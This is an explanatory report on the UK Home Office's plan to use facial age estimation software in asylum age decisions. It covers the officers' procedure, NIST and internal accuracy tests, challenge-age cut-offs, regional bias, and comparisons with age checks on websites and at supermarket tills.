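# Facial age estimation in asylum age decisions: does it automate them, and who is responsible?

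## The age decision at the border and the tool proposed for it

The UK Home Office, the government department in charge of immigration, plans to use software that estimates age from a photograph to help decide which young asylum seekers count as children. Critics say the software will in effect make the decision. The Home Office's *Facial age estimation* (2026), a public guide dated 29 May, calls this a misconception and says that immigration officers "remain responsible" for the decision and that the software gives them additional information.

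When Home Office officers doubt a person's age, they make an initial age decision, usually at the border, on whether to treat the person as an adult or a child. Doubts arise because many people who seek asylum arrive without papers. Some adults claim to be under 18 to avoid removal or to get the protection given to children, and some people do not know when they were born. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, reports 6,400 age cases in the year to March 2026. Officers initially assessed 43% of them as adults, or roughly 2,750 people.

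### How officers reach the decision

*Assessing age* (2026), the Home Office's instructions for staff, reached version 13.0 on 24 June. It requires officers to decide about age when a person is subject to immigration control, the evidence is not enough to be sure of the person's age, and the officers doubt the age the person gives. Officers may doubt a claim to be an adult as well as a claim to be a child. A child may claim to be an adult because traffickers have demanded it, or in order to live with older friends or work instead of going to school.

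Officers first ask for documents. A genuine passport or national identity card in the person's name is usually enough to prove age. A match with an earlier visa application is very strong evidence if officials accepted the passport as genuine at the time. A picture of a document on a phone carries much less weight. Many people who reach the border, often by small boat, have none of these.

There are three possible outcomes:

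1. Officers treat the person as an adult. They may do so on clear documentary evidence, on a signed admission, on an earlier full age assessment that put the person at 18 or over, or because two officers have found that the person's looks and manner very strongly suggest someone significantly over 18.
2. Officers treat the person as a child and regard the matter as settled, because documents or a full assessment support it or because they have decided to accept the claimed age despite some doubt.
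3. Officers treat the person as a child for the time being, until someone has assessed the person's age further.

If a new arrival has no papers and maintains a claim to be a child, officers can normally treat them as an adult only on the basis of their appearance and demeanour. The Home Office deliberately sets a high threshold for this judgement. Both officers must find that appearance and demeanour "very strongly" suggest the person is significantly over 18, and there must be little or no supporting evidence for the claimed age. An officer who thinks the claimant could possibly be under 18 must not make this finding.

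The Home Office has chosen not to define "significantly over 18" in years, but it gives staff some markers. Where a case is objectively borderline, for example between 16 and 20, officers must not rely on appearance and demeanour alone. The instructions also cite a 2020 High Court ruling against Kent County Council, whose social workers had used a shortened assessment to conclude that a claimant was an adult, possibly as young as 20. The court held the assessment unlawful because it made too little allowance for error. When officers find someone significantly over 18, the estimated date of birth they record must not make the person exactly 18. Together, these markers suggest a working threshold somewhere above 20.

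The officers look at a person's height, build, facial hair, skin lines, voice pitch, posture, eye contact and clothes, and at how the person copes with being questioned. The Home Office attaches a warning to most of these. In some populations boys grow facial hair early. A long and traumatic journey can make a face look older, and the person may soon look younger after some rest and care. The clothes may have come from a charity during the journey. Someone who avoids eye contact may be showing politeness or fear of officials. Officers can give only limited weight to what they see of a person's manner in a short meeting.

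An officer who concludes that a person is significantly over 18 must then pass the case to a second officer, who holds at least the grade of chief immigration officer, higher executive officer or higher officer. The second officer must assess the claimant's age independently and in person, with at least as much information as the first officer had, and after talking to the claimant or watching the claimant deal with other people. A photograph is not enough because, according to the Home Office, photographs are static and flat, and lighting, exposure and camera quality can change how old a person looks.

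That last rule is in tension with software that works only from a photograph. It governs how the second officer forms a view, not what other evidence officers may consult, so it does not forbid the software. But the weaknesses that the Home Office lists are weaknesses of photographs, and they remain when a program, rather than a person, examines the picture.

The procedure does not require a social worker to attend, but officers must give significant weight to the view of any who does, because social workers deal with children every day and may have spent longer with the claimant. If the social worker thinks the claimant is a child, the Home Office considers it "highly unlikely" that officers could confidently find otherwise. The assessing officers are still solely responsible for the finding.

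If the officers are not confident, they give the person the benefit of the doubt and treat them as a child. They refer an unaccompanied claimant to a local authority, with a form explaining why they doubt the age. The authority can accept the claimed age in writing. If it shares the doubt, it carries out a Merton-compliant assessment or, in eligible cases, asks the National Age Assessment Board, a Home Office body, to do so. This is a fuller inquiry, normally by social workers, that meets standards set by the English courts and is named after a case against the London borough of Merton. The assessors decide age on the balance of probabilities, the ordinary civil standard of proof. The Home Office is bound by the Board's result and gives significant weight to a local authority's.

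Officers at the British border controls in northern France apply the same test, but they refer a person whose age remains in doubt to the French police rather than to a British local authority.

### What follows from each outcome

Jha's *Classified Before Heard* (2026), an article for the Refugee Law Initiative's blog, describes the initial age decision as determining which system of protection a person enters. A young person whom officers class as an adult goes into adult asylum accommodation and through the adult asylum procedure. Local authorities' duties under the Children Act 1989, including the duty to provide a home, no longer apply in the same way. The young person also loses the right to have a responsible adult at the asylum interview. Officials deciding the claim may be less generous about gaps in the account and may not consider forms of persecution particular to children. *Asylum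 by Algorithm*, a June 2026 investigation by Lighthouse Reports, notes that children classed as adults often have to share bedrooms with adults they do not know, and that they can be detained and forcibly removed.

The age classification matters most in law when it affects detention. The Immigration Act 1971 bars the detention of unaccompanied children except in very exceptional circumstances, and a person classed as an adult loses that protection in practice. The Home Office points out that it does not detain most of the people it assesses as adults. It also warns its staff that detention can damage a child's physical and mental health and development, can terrify a child who has been locked up before, and leaves the child alongside adults. If a detained person later turns out to have been a child, the detention may have been unlawful even if officers reasonably believed the person was an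 adult.

The age decision also affects possible victims of trafficking. When there are reasonable grounds to think that someone is a victim of modern slavery and may be under 18, officials arranging support must by law assume that the person is a child. The assumption lasts until a local authority assesses the person's age or it is determined in another way. If two officers find that the person is significantly over 18, that counts as a determination, so it can end the assumption before any social worker is involved.

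A person officers treat as a child goes into local authority care if unaccompanied, does not live with adult asylum seekers, and has a responsible adult at the main asylum interview. While the person's age is disputed, the Home Office records the date of birth they claim and adds a marker that it is in doubt, so that the registration card does not block access to children's services.

An adult who passes as a child may put younger people at risk when sharing a foster home or classroom with them. The Home Office acknowledges that its benefit-of-the-doubt rule creates this risk, and requires officers to tell the local authority clearly about their doubts so that the authority can take precautions. An adult in children's services also takes up support intended for children.

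Only one of these two mistakes automatically leads to a second inquiry. If officers wrongly treat an unaccompanied adult as a child while the age is still in doubt, the case is referred to the local authority, which considers the person's age again. If they wrongly class a child as an adult based on appearance and manner, the Home Office tells the claimant by letter that a person who disagrees can approach a local authority as a possible child in need, and officers must review the decision if they receive relevant new evidence. Jha notes that there is no right of appeal, only judicial review, and that the decision usually comes before the young person has consulted a lawyer. Wrongly classing a child as an adult is therefore harder to correct. But the opposite mistake may be at least as harmful while it lasts, because an adult placed among children can put several of them at risk before the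 fuller assessment is finished.

### What the software does

Facial age estimation (FAE) is software that estimates a person's age from an image of the face, without identifying the person. POST describes a process in which someone takes or uploads a picture, the program converts it into numbers that represent the face, and a model that its developers have trained on faces of known age uses those numbers to produce an estimate. The process takes seconds, and the estimate can be an age in years, an age range, or a classification of the person as over or under a threshold.

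People often confuse facial age estimation with facial recognition, which compares a face with stored images to establish who someone is. Developers train recognition systems on pairs of photographs labelled by identity, whereas an age estimator learns from single photographs labelled by age and does not search a database when in use. Both differ from age verification, which checks a claimed age against a trusted source, such as a passport, that most people in these disputes do not have.

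The Home Office intends officers to use the software only in doubtful cases. An officer who is satisfied from the start that someone is a child would not run it. In doubtful cases, the officer would compare their own judgement with the estimate and then decide, taking account of demeanour and all other information. The department also rules out using the software in place of a Merton-compliant assessment. In *Age Assurance* (2026), a written answer to Parliament on 8 June, the Home Office minister Alex Norris said that trained staff "will always make the final decision".

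These assurances establish who formally takes the decision, but not how much the estimate will sway that person. The "significantly over 18" test depends on how confident each officer is, and the Home Office presents greater confidence among front-line staff as one of the software's benefits. An officer who hesitates has to treat the claimant as a child, but may no longer hesitate after seeing a high estimate. The Home Office could reply that a low estimate would make an overconfident officer think again, and it might. A policy statement cannot establish which effect is larger, because that depends on how officers behave.

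Ministers have also described the purpose in stronger terms than the guide does. According to *Home Office awards contract, plans 2027 implementation for using AI*, a report by the specialist news service Electronic Immigration Network, Norris spoke of adults who exploit the system with false claims and said the government was "rolling out AI technology to put a stop to this". Jo Schofield of the British Association of Social Workers objected that this turns a duty to safeguard children into a hunt for adults. The association says social workers should assess age because they can consider a young person's background and life so far, while the software analyses only the face.

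The critics want different things. Human Rights Watch's *The UK's Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026) calls on the government to scrap the plan, citing Home Office tests in which the technology performed worse on some groups, notably Africans. The Refugee and Migrant Children's Consortium, a coalition of refugee and children's organisations, takes the narrower position that AI should never be the determinative basis for deciding age, as EIN reported in June 2026. Officially, the Home Office already agrees. Jha is more concerned with timing, because the estimate would arrive at the first decision, before anyone considers the asylum claim. Jha argues that this could turn a cautious procedure into a gate that some children never get through, even if the department calls the tool "assistive".

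### The plan and where it stands

The government prepared to assess age from bones and teeth before it turned to photographs. Regulations that came into force in January 2024 allow X-rays and MRI scans of various body parts for this purpose. In an Immigration White Paper of 12 May 2025, the present government promised to make age assessment more robust and to explore scientific and technological methods, including artificial intelligence.

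The Home Office announced its choice on 22 July 2025 in *Age assessment checks* (2025), a written statement to Parliament. Angela Eagle, then border security minister, wrote that facial age estimation was probably the most cost-effective option. She expected it to produce workable results much faster than X-rays or scans, at a fraction of the cost and without a medical procedure. She did not rule out other techniques in future, but the Home Office has since confirmed that it is no longer pursuing X-rays and scans. Subject to testing, she hoped to build the software into the age assessment system during 2026.

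That timetable slipped. The Home Office published a tender notice on 1 September 2025, with a closing date of 3 October. The notice said the software would have "multiple use cases" and gave estimating the age of people without identity documents as an example, so the purchase was not tied to asylum alone (Home Office, 2025). The Home Office expected testing and analysis to begin on 2 February 2026. When a member of the House of Lords asked why this had not happened, the minister Lord Hanson replied that a testing and evaluation phase had taken longer than expected and had delayed the outcome of the procurement (Home Office, *Asylum*, 2026).

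The department awarded the contract on 28 May 2026, the day before it published its guide. The main contractor is Akhter Computers, a British IT company, and the age estimation software comes from a subcontractor, Cognitec Systems, a German company known for facial recognition. Biometric Update's *UK selects Cognitec for facial age estimation in asylum assessments* gives the contract's value as £322,000 over three years from 1 June. The article also describes the award as a step into operational use, which was premature. The Home Office says it is testing the software throughout 2026 and plans to introduce it at the border in 2027. EIN, citing the BBC, reports a planned rollout in mid-2027 and a trial on live asylum cases that year at Western Jet Foil, the processing centre in Dover. The minister Sarah Jones said in answer to a parliamentary question on 4 June that implementation was subject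 to validation and assurance (Home Office, 2026).

The tool is not yet in use. When Jha wrote on 2 November 2026, the plan was still to test it through the year and start using it at the border in 2027. In October the campaign group Foxglove, in *Email Shabana Mahmood*, accused the Home Secretary of refusing to publish the official impact assessments. The current instructions to officers have no section on facial age estimation, so the Home Office still has to add rules before the first live case, including on whether the second officer may see the estimate before forming an independent view, and what officers should do when the estimate and a social worker disagree.

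## How a photograph becomes "over 18" or "under 18"

The Home Office has not yet written the rules for officers who will see an age estimate, but other people will already have shaped what those officers see. Developers choose the faces used to train the software. Someone sets the threshold between adult and child, and someone decides whether officers see an age, a range or a one-word answer. Each choice affects how many children are classed as adults.

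### From a face to a number

To a computer, a photograph is a grid of coloured dots. The US government's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tests age estimation software on several sets of photographs. Its border photographs measure only 240 by 300 dots, with about 38 between the eyes, according to its report card on Cognitec's latest algorithm (NIST, 2026).

Developers train the age estimation model on a very large number of photographs of people whose ages are known. After each batch of photographs, the training procedure compares the model's estimates with the true ages and adjusts its internal settings slightly to reduce the error. In older systems, engineers chose what to measure, such as wrinkles, skin texture and the proportions of the face. Most developers now use deep neural networks, which learn useful patterns from the pixels without anyone specifying them.

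This change made the estimates more accurate and harder to explain. The white paper *Facial Age Estimation: A Research Roadmap* (Guest, Lievens and colleagues, 2025) describes methods that highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the result, but cautions that these may not correspond to anything a person could put into words. An officer can ask a colleague why a claimant looks 21, but can't get a comparable explanation from the software.

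Training also tends to push teenagers' estimates upwards. If a face could plausibly belong to someone of 16 or someone of 24, a model trained to minimise its average error does best by guessing an age in between. It therefore tends to overestimate the ages of young people and underestimate those of older people. *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (Hanaoka, Ngan and colleagues, 2024), NIST's continuing study of these programs, reports results that fit this explanation. It breaks down the errors by sex and six regions of birth. In all twelve groups, algorithms from CyberLink, Daon and Dermalog overestimated the ages of 17-year-olds on average. CyberLink's newer algorithm, on average, underestimated the ages of 30-year-old women from every region.

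The software usually returns an age even when the photograph is poor. Hanaoka and colleagues point out that a deep neural network will process any grid of pixels, whatever it shows. The Cognitec algorithm they tested in 2025 failed to return an age for only about 0.2% of border photographs. An age estimated from a dark or tilted photograph is less reliable, but it looks the same as a reliable one.

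The estimate can also change when the person has not. The artist Noah Kalina has photographed himself every day since 2000, in nearly the same pose, and NIST bought 1,991 of the pictures and ran 33 algorithms on them. From one day's picture to the next, the estimate changed by an average of one to three years, depending on the algorithm. Every algorithm was also wrong about his age by at least three years on average, and most of the early algorithms almost always guessed too high. Averaging the estimates from several pictures would smooth out the daily changes, but it would not help someone whose age the software consistently overestimates. Although the Home Office describes the technique as repeatable, a program that always gives the same estimate for one picture can still give a different estimate for a picture taken the next day.

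### From a number to a category

To turn an estimated age such as 19.3 into a category such as "adult", someone has to choose a cut-off. Setting it at 18, the legal boundary, leaves no room for error in the estimate. The usual remedy is a challenge age, a cut-off set above 18 so that people whose estimate falls below it are not treated as adults on the estimate alone.

An invented example shows how much depends on this choice. Suppose the software's estimates for 17-year-olds follow a bell curve with an average of 18, one year too high, and a standard deviation of 3 years. About two-thirds of the estimates then fall between 15 and 21. Suppose also that estimates for 22-year-olds average 22, with the same spread.

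| Cut-off | 17-year-old classed as adult | 22-year-old classed as child |
|---|---|---|
| 18 | 50% | 9% |
| 21 | 16% | 37% |
| 25 | 1% | 84% |

Only the cut-off changes between rows; the software and the faces stay the same. Raising the cut-off from 18 to 25 reduces a 17-year-old's risk of being classed as an adult from one in two to one in a hundred, but it also means most 22-year-olds are classed as children. Older adults are much less affected, since with the same spread of estimates only about 5% of 30-year-olds would fall below 25.

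This is awkward for the Home Office because an adult who can plausibly claim to be 17 is more likely to be 20 or 22 than 30. Ministers say they want to catch these adults, but a challenge age high enough to protect nearly all 17-year-olds would let most of them through. A low cut-off would catch more of them, but would also wrongly treat many children as adults. Better software would narrow the spread of estimates and make the choice easier, but someone would still have to decide how many adults it is acceptable to place among children to keep one child out of adult accommodation.

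Where to set the cut-off is a policy decision. NIST declines to recommend cut-offs because different uses and jurisdictions need different ones. The Home Office says in its public guide that systems checking whether someone is over 18 commonly use a challenge age of 25. It suggests that the software could allow a margin similar to the one officers already apply, but does not name a figure. Whoever sets the cut-off will do so before any officer sees a case, and it will apply to every case that follows.

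A shop customer who falls below a challenge age can show a driving licence, but most asylum claimants whose age is disputed have no papers. Their second check is a local authority's inquiry, which takes much longer, and they normally live among children while it goes on.

Small technical details, such as whether an estimate exactly at the cut-off counts as a pass, can change the result. NIST asked developers for two functions, one that estimates a person's age and one that answers whether the person has reached a given age. The French company Unissey wrote the second function to answer yes only when the estimate was above the cut-off, whereas NIST's test also counted estimates equal to it. Because Unissey's software estimates age in whole years, a person had to be estimated at 26 or older to pass as 25. On photographs taken in immigration offices, this difference alone reduced the share of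 14- to 17-year-old girls who passed as 25 from 12.7% to 7.4%.

### A number, a range or a yes

The form of the answer determines how much the officer still has to decide. Take an estimate of 21 from software whose errors average out at zero, again with a standard deviation of 3 years. There are several honest ways to display it:

- **An age.** The officer sees "21" and has to judge whether that means significantly over 18. A bare number gives no sign of how far off it may be, so the officer needs to know the typical error and remember to allow for it.
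- **A range.** The officer sees "16 to 26" if the designers want the range to contain the true age nine times in ten, or "19 to 23" if they are content with half the time. The wide range reminds the officer that the claimant could be a child. The narrow one hides this.
- **A yes or no.** The officer sees "over" if the cut-off is 21 and "under" if it is 25. Whoever chose the cut-off has already weighed the risk of error, and the officer can only go along with the answer or reject it.

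The Home Office describes all three forms of output in its guide but does not commit to one. If officers see a plain age, a challenge age protects claimants only if the officers apply it themselves. If they see only "over" or "under", they cannot distinguish a claimant the software estimated to be just over the threshold from one it estimated to be 35.

The Home Office also writes that algorithms tend to be better at judging whether someone is past a threshold than at giving an exact age. That is true of a general population, because most people are nowhere near the threshold and an error of three years leaves them on the correct side. It helps little in disputed cases, where most people are likely to be close to the threshold. Hanaoka and colleagues also found no evidence that purpose-built yes-or-no functions are more accurate than estimating an age and comparing it with the cut-off, and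 several developers had built their yes-or-no functions to do exactly that.

### What NIST has measured

NIST's tests are the largest public source of evidence. Developers submit their algorithms, and NIST runs them on about eleven million photographs of people whose ages it knows. There are four main sets:

- visa photographs from US consular offices in Mexico
- police mugshots taken after arrests in the United States
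- "application" photographs, taken at interviews in US immigration offices with proper lighting and a plain background
- "border" photographs, taken by immigration officers who point a webcam at arriving travellers

The main measure of accuracy is the mean absolute error, the average number of years between the estimated and true age, whether the estimate is too high or too low. On the visa photographs, the best result improved from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 in NIST's 2024 report. The Home Office was still quoting 3.1 in May 2026, although NIST's August 2025 update had reported a best result of 2.6. These averages cover people of all ages, most of them well past 18. For the ages relevant to asylum age decisions, the Home Office puts the top systems' error at around 2.5 years.

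This happens to match the invented 17-year-old above, whose estimates miss the true age by 2.5 years on average. The same average error can produce very different outcomes. With a cut-off of 18, a program that always guessed 2.5 years too high would class every 17-year-old as an adult, while one that always guessed 2.5 years too low would class none of them as adults. Hanaoka and colleagues warn that the mean absolute error is the wrong measure for threshold checks, because it does not count how many estimates are far too high.

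The relevant error is classing a child as an adult, which NIST calls a false positive and the Home Office's internal evaluation calls a false reject. An algorithm that Cognitec submitted in July 2025 rarely made this error with good photographs. In those taken in immigration offices, it estimated that 0.5% of boys and 1.4% of girls aged 14 to 17 were 25 or over. With border photographs, the figure rose to about 5% for both. NIST regards the two sets as showing the same kinds of people, so most of the tenfold increase for boys probably comes from differences in the photographs. The average error in estimated age for these teenagers also rose, from about 2 years to more than 3.

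In the same tests, Cognitec's 2025 algorithm needed a cut-off of 23 on the office photographs to keep the share of 17-year-olds classed as adults below 10%, 24 to keep it below 5%, and 27 to keep it below 1%. With a cut-off of 25, it estimated that 14% of adults were under 25. That share would be far higher among the adults whom officers have to judge, because few older adults claim to be children, whereas NIST gave equal weight to every year of age from 18 to 71.

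Photograph quality also helps explain why suppliers can report smaller errors than independent tests find. POST notes that Yoti, a British company that sells age checks, reports an average error of 1.3 years for 13- to 17-year-olds. NIST tested a Yoti algorithm from July 2025 on people aged 14 to 17. In office photographs, it measured errors of 1.6 years for boys and 3.1 for girls. In border photographs, the errors were 3.0 years for boys and 5.0 for girls. The age bands differ slightly and the versions may too, but a buyer who relied on the company's figure would expect much smaller errors at a border than NIST measured.

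By these standards, the Home Office's supplier, Cognitec, compares well with its competitors. Cognitec (2025) announced that its algorithm had the best average ranking in NIST's test across both sexes and all six regions. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reports that errors and demographic gaps were falling among the newest entries in May 2026. Any doubts about Cognitec's accuracy at the border therefore also apply to most of its competitors.

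### Errors by region and sex

NIST groups people by region of birth as a rough stand-in for ethnicity. Error rates differ widely between these groups, even in the well-lit office photographs. With a cut-off of 25, Cognitec's 2025 algorithm classed 9% of 17-year-old girls born in West Africa as adults, compared with 8% of those born in East Africa and 0.6% of those born in Eastern Europe. Among boys, it was 4% for West Africa and zero for Eastern Europe. Because the samples are small, the African figures have a margin of error of several percentage points, but this is not large enough to account for the difference.

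In 2026 journalists examined Cognitec's newer algorithm, which the company submitted to NIST that April. Lighthouse Reports' *Using a leaked report and NIST data to audit facial age estimation* explains how they extracted the numbers behind the charts on NIST's report card. For each possible cut-off, the card gives the share of 16-year-olds whose estimated age reaches it. If 70% reach 17 and 60% reach 18, 10% were estimated to be 17. The journalists could reconstruct the full spread of estimates by repeating this subtraction.

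In tests with a cut-off of 18, the software classed more than two-thirds of 16-year-olds in the border photographs as adults, and more than a third of those in the office photographs. Across NIST's datasets, it classed more than half of 16-year-olds born in West Africa as adults, compared with fewer than a quarter of those born in Eastern Europe. People from Sub-Saharan Africa were the largest group of asylum seekers whose age officials assessed in 2025, while Europeans made up less than 2%. Differences between the sexes were less consistent, with boys misclassified more often in the border photographs and girls in the office ones.

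The two-thirds figure assumes a cut-off of 18, which the Home Office has not said it will use. The 2025 results show that the share would be much smaller with a challenge age in the twenties. But if the software simply displayed an estimated age, an officer looking at a 16-year-old would see 18 or more in most cases.

Raising the challenge age can widen the relative gap between groups of children, even though fewer in each group are misclassified as adults. Lighthouse Reports calculated that a 16-year-old from West Africa was more than twice as likely as one from Eastern Europe to be classed as an adult with a cut-off of 18, and more than ten times as likely with a cut-off of 24.

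This follows from the shape of a bell curve. To extend the invented example, suppose the software's estimates for 17-year-olds average 18 in one group and 20 in another, with a standard deviation of 3 years in both. With a cut-off of 18, it classes 50% of the first group and 75% of the second as adults, so the second group's risk is one and a half times as high. With a cut-off of 25, the shares are 1% and 5%, so the gap shrinks from 25 percentage points to 4, but the second group's risk is about five times as high. Only the far end of each curve is above the higher cut-off, and a small shift in the average makes a large proportional difference there.

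The higher cut-off is plainly better for a child from West Africa, since the chance of being wrongly classed falls steeply. The ratio matters more to anyone asking who bears the remaining errors, because those would fall overwhelmingly on African children. But an algorithm can also have a good ratio because it does badly for everyone. In NIST's test, one from the Chinese company Hangzhou AILU placed between 34% and 68% of 17-year-old boys at 25 or over, depending on their region, yet it showed some of the least inequality by NIST's measure.

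The Home Office could even out the rates by using a separate cut-off for each region. Officers would then draw the line between adult and child according to a person's origin, which may itself be disputed.

Cognitec told the journalists it was not allowed to comment on the Home Office project or its testing methods, but said it was diversifying its training and testing data and changing how it trains its networks. It also said demographic bias affects every algorithm in NIST's test, that the causes are extremely complex and often related to image quality, and that its own bias is "low compared to other algorithms of similar accuracy". NIST's 2025 figures give that comparison some support. For 17-year-old boys, the differences between regions were slightly smaller for Cognitec than for the similarly accurate algorithms from Idemia and Regula. The point about image quality is less convincing,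 because wide gaps also appear in the office photographs, where lighting and background are controlled.

### The Home Office's own evaluation

The Home Office had evidence of similar problems before it announced its plan in July 2025. The evidence was in an internal evaluation dated April 2025, which the department refused to release under freedom of information law but Lighthouse Reports later obtained. The evaluation compared seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, most of them visa and residence permit photographs. A smaller number showed asylum seekers, including about 500 people whom officials had photographed at first encounter, when most age disputes begin.

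The evaluation mainly discusses the best-performing supplier, which it does not name and which may or may not be Cognitec. On average, this supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18, and it was less accurate for female faces. Its average error for men and boys from Sub-Saharan Africa was double that for other groups. For girls under 18 from the same region, the average error was 4.6 years.

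An error of that size could make a 14-year-old appear to be an adult. The 4.6 years is an average that counts guesses that are too low as well as too high, and some girls will have had larger errors. Because this software tended to overestimate minors' ages, many of the errors probably went in the harmful direction. A 16-year-old girl would have to be overestimated by nine years to be classed as an adult under a standard challenge age of 25, but by only five years under a cut-off of 21.

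According to the evaluation, a higher threshold would class fewer children as adults but more adults as children, so it was important to consider where to set it. More than a year later, the public guide still did not give a threshold.

In response to the findings, the Home Office repeated to Lighthouse Reports its assurances that the software only assists officers and that officers give claimants the benefit of the doubt when their age is uncertain. It also said it had commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the testing independently. It did not dispute the error figures. Its assurances depend on officers remaining uncertain when they should and recognising when an estimate is likely to be wrong.

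### New arrivals at the border

None of these tests shows how the software performs on someone who has just arrived by small boat. The nearest evidence comes from about 500 first-encounter photographs in the Home Office evaluation. These were of "routinely worse" quality than pictures of the same people taken months later. The evaluators also thought that ageing caused by the stress of trauma or the journey appeared to affect accuracy, but they could not test this systematically.

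They could not separate the two causes because, by the time officials took the later photographs, the people had rested and the pictures were better. The remedy depends on which cause is the main one. If bad pictures are to blame, the Home Office can buy better cameras and lights. If exhaustion has changed the face, the software's estimate will be wrong even with a perfect photograph, and the remedy is to wait until the person has recovered, which would defeat the purpose of a tool meant for the first hours after arrival.

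Five hundred people is also a small sample once divided by age, sex and region. If 50 of them were 16- and 17-year-old boys from East Africa, and the software classed 20% of those boys as adults, the true rate for that group could easily be from about 10% to 30%.

NIST's border photographs are a closer match than its office ones, but they show cooperative travellers entering the United States, and NIST removed pictures in which software detected more than one face. Its regional comparison covers 34 countries, including Sudan, Somalia, Ethiopia and Afghanistan, but not Eritrea, Iran, Iraq or Syria, from which many people seek asylum in Britain. The Home Office guide describes the coverage differently, listing Western Europe and Central America among six regions and treating Africa as a single region. NIST also describes the algorithms it tests as prototypes, so the version officers eventually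 use may behave differently.

The measured error rate also depends on the mix of ages in the test. On office photographs, Cognitec's 2025 algorithm placed 0.3% of 14-year-olds and 2.7% of 17-year-olds at 25 or over. A test with many younger children will therefore make the software look safer than it would be for people who mostly say they are 16 or 17. Hanaoka and colleagues advise testing any working system on the ages and sexes it will be used on.

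Officers will use the software only on people whose age they already doubt, and even a test with the correct ages and nationalities could miss the resulting errors. Children in that group are likely to look older than they are. The software also estimates age from the face, so it will probably overestimate their ages more often than it does for the average child of the same age. An officer might then take the estimate as independent confirmation, when the same facial features caused both errors.

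This is also hard to measure, because a test needs people whose true age is known, and the people in these disputes mostly have no reliable proof of it. Those whose age officials can establish later, for example from a passport, may differ from the rest.

Officers make mistakes without software too. POST reports that 17% of the people initially judged to be adults between July and December 2025 were later found to be children. That is the share of adult findings that turned out to be wrong. It isn't comparable with the two-thirds of 16-year-olds whom Cognitec's software put over 18 in border photographs, which is the share of children the software would get wrong at one particular cut-off. To find out whether officers or software are more accurate, the Home Office would need to have both judge the same people.

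## Websites and shops, where the estimate can decide by itself

The Home Office presents facial age estimation as an everyday technology that most people have probably encountered on a website or at a supermarket self-checkout. Websites do use it on a huge scale, and the software often makes the decision with no person involved. The Home Office promises that this will not happen at the border. Supermarkets are a weaker example because they cannot legally use it to sell alcohol in England and Wales.

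### An online check from selfie to access

The Online Safety Act 2023 requires pornography sites, and other services that allow the content most harmful to children, to use a "highly effective" way of telling whether a user is a child. Ofcom, which enforces the Act, lists seven methods that can meet this standard, including facial age estimation. Its *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) uses data from 32 services. Their users completed more than 69 million age checks in the second half of 2025, 23 times as many as in the six months before. On the pornography sites, 68% of the checks completed between July and November used facial age estimation.

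Sites differ in the details, but a check usually runs like this:

1. The visitor reaches an age gate and chooses a method. The services Ofcom studied offered three on average.
2. A visitor who chooses facial age estimation looks into the camera of a phone or computer. Most services also test for "liveness", to stop a child from holding up a picture or video of an adult.
3. The software estimates the visitor's age. Almost all the pornography sites buy this from an outside company, which may pass on little more than the result.
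4. If the estimate reaches the challenge age, often 25, the visitor gets in.
5. If it does not, the visitor has to prove their age in another way, for example by photographing a passport, which software then matches to a live picture. A visitor who can't do so stays out.

Suppose a site uses a challenge age of 25. A 40-year-old estimated at 37 gets in at once, and a 22-year-old estimated at 23 gets in after showing a passport. A 17-year-old estimated at 20 has no proof of being 18 and stays out. Another 17-year-old, estimated at 26, gets in without any further check. No one at the company needs to look at any of these people, so the decisions are automated in the ordinary sense, whether or not they meet the legal test.

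The second step is not rare. On average, the checks in Ofcom's sample found only 58% of the people who completed one to be over 18, or over the challenge age if the service used one. That figure covers every method of checking age, and some of those who did not pass were children. Ofcom could not tell how many of that group later proved their age in another way.

Staff usually get involved only if a user appeals. Some services have staff review the case, others only offer a different method, and two let some users do no more than repeat the method that failed. Only six of the 32 services gave Ofcom figures on how many appeals had succeeded. The services therefore have little idea how often they turn away adults by mistake.

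The challenge age is also less widely used than the Home Office's description suggests. Nearly all the pornography sites that estimated age from faces used one. But Ofcom also looked at five social media services that ask for an age check before showing adult content. Four of them estimated age from faces without a challenge age, the main safeguard, even though they had a legal duty and a regulator watching them. Ofcom has told services to add a challenge age or show that something else works equally well.

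A planned ban on social media for under-16s will be a harder test for the software. Stanciuc (2026), in *UK social media ban*, reports that the ban is due to start in March 2027 and will cover ten of the biggest platforms. In October 2026 Ofcom accepted facial age estimation as one of four suitable methods for an age limit of 16, but suggested that platforms back it up with a second method because it can be wrong by a few years. POST quotes a warning in a government study that even software with an average error of one or two years can estimate a 16-year-old's age as 18.

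This is a closer parallel to the asylum problem than a pornography site is, because many users will be within a year or two of the age limit. According to Stanciuc, all four of Ofcom's methods for this case depend on photo ID at some point, and 16- and 17-year-olds without any would need to get some.

### The platform's responsibility

The company that runs the website is responsible for the check, even if it bought the software. Ofcom expects it to investigate its supplier regularly and to make sure that no change to the settings has weakened the check. Ofcom's *Guidance on highly effective age assurance and other Part 5 duties* describes the main duty of pornography providers as ensuring that children are "not normally able" to encounter pornography on their sites. Because "normally" allows for some errors, a provider is responsible for how well its process works overall, and one child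 getting through does not by itself put it in breach.

Ofcom can fine a provider up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. By July 2026 it had fined seven providers of pornography and other adult sites, and the largest fine was £1.35 million. It gave priority to sites that were gaining users because they had no age checks, so it is hard to tell from these cases what would happen to a provider whose check made too many mistakes.

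Australia also puts the duty on the platform. Since 10 December 2025, social media companies have had to take "reasonable steps" to stop children under 16 from holding accounts. They face fines of up to A$49.5 million for failing to do so, according to AdNews' *Social media given a 'how to' on keeping children out* (2025). The official guidance sets no legally enforceable standard of accuracy and does not require platforms to check every user, as Information Age's *Social media firms not required to check all Australians ages* explains. Like Ofcom, Julie Inman Grant, the commissioner in charge, treats the estimate as one check among several. She recommends a "waterfall" of different checks, with a prompt review for people who think the result is wrong. Biometric Update's *Australia clarifies online age check expectations with regulatory guidance* quotes her as saying that this lets platforms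 manage the risks from errors in estimation.

### At the supermarket till

In 2021 Yoti began testing its software in several supermarkets. Biometric Update's *UK supermarkets trial Yoti age estimation biometrics for alcohol purchases* describes a camera built into the self-checkout. A customer buying wine would look into the camera while the software estimated their age. If the estimate was high enough, the till would approve the sale. Otherwise, it would call a member of staff to ask for ID.

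Most of the published claims about the results come from the supplier, Yoti. It said that its software had stopped underage customers from buying restricted goods, that it was more accurate than human judgement and that most customers liked it. Biometric Update's *UK age verification pilots boost case for check out facial estimation systems* reports that the suppliers' trade association called the trials a comprehensive success. Yoti and the association both had an interest in changing the law. Stopping some underage customers also does not show how many the software missed. Finding that out would require checking the real ages of the customers it approved.

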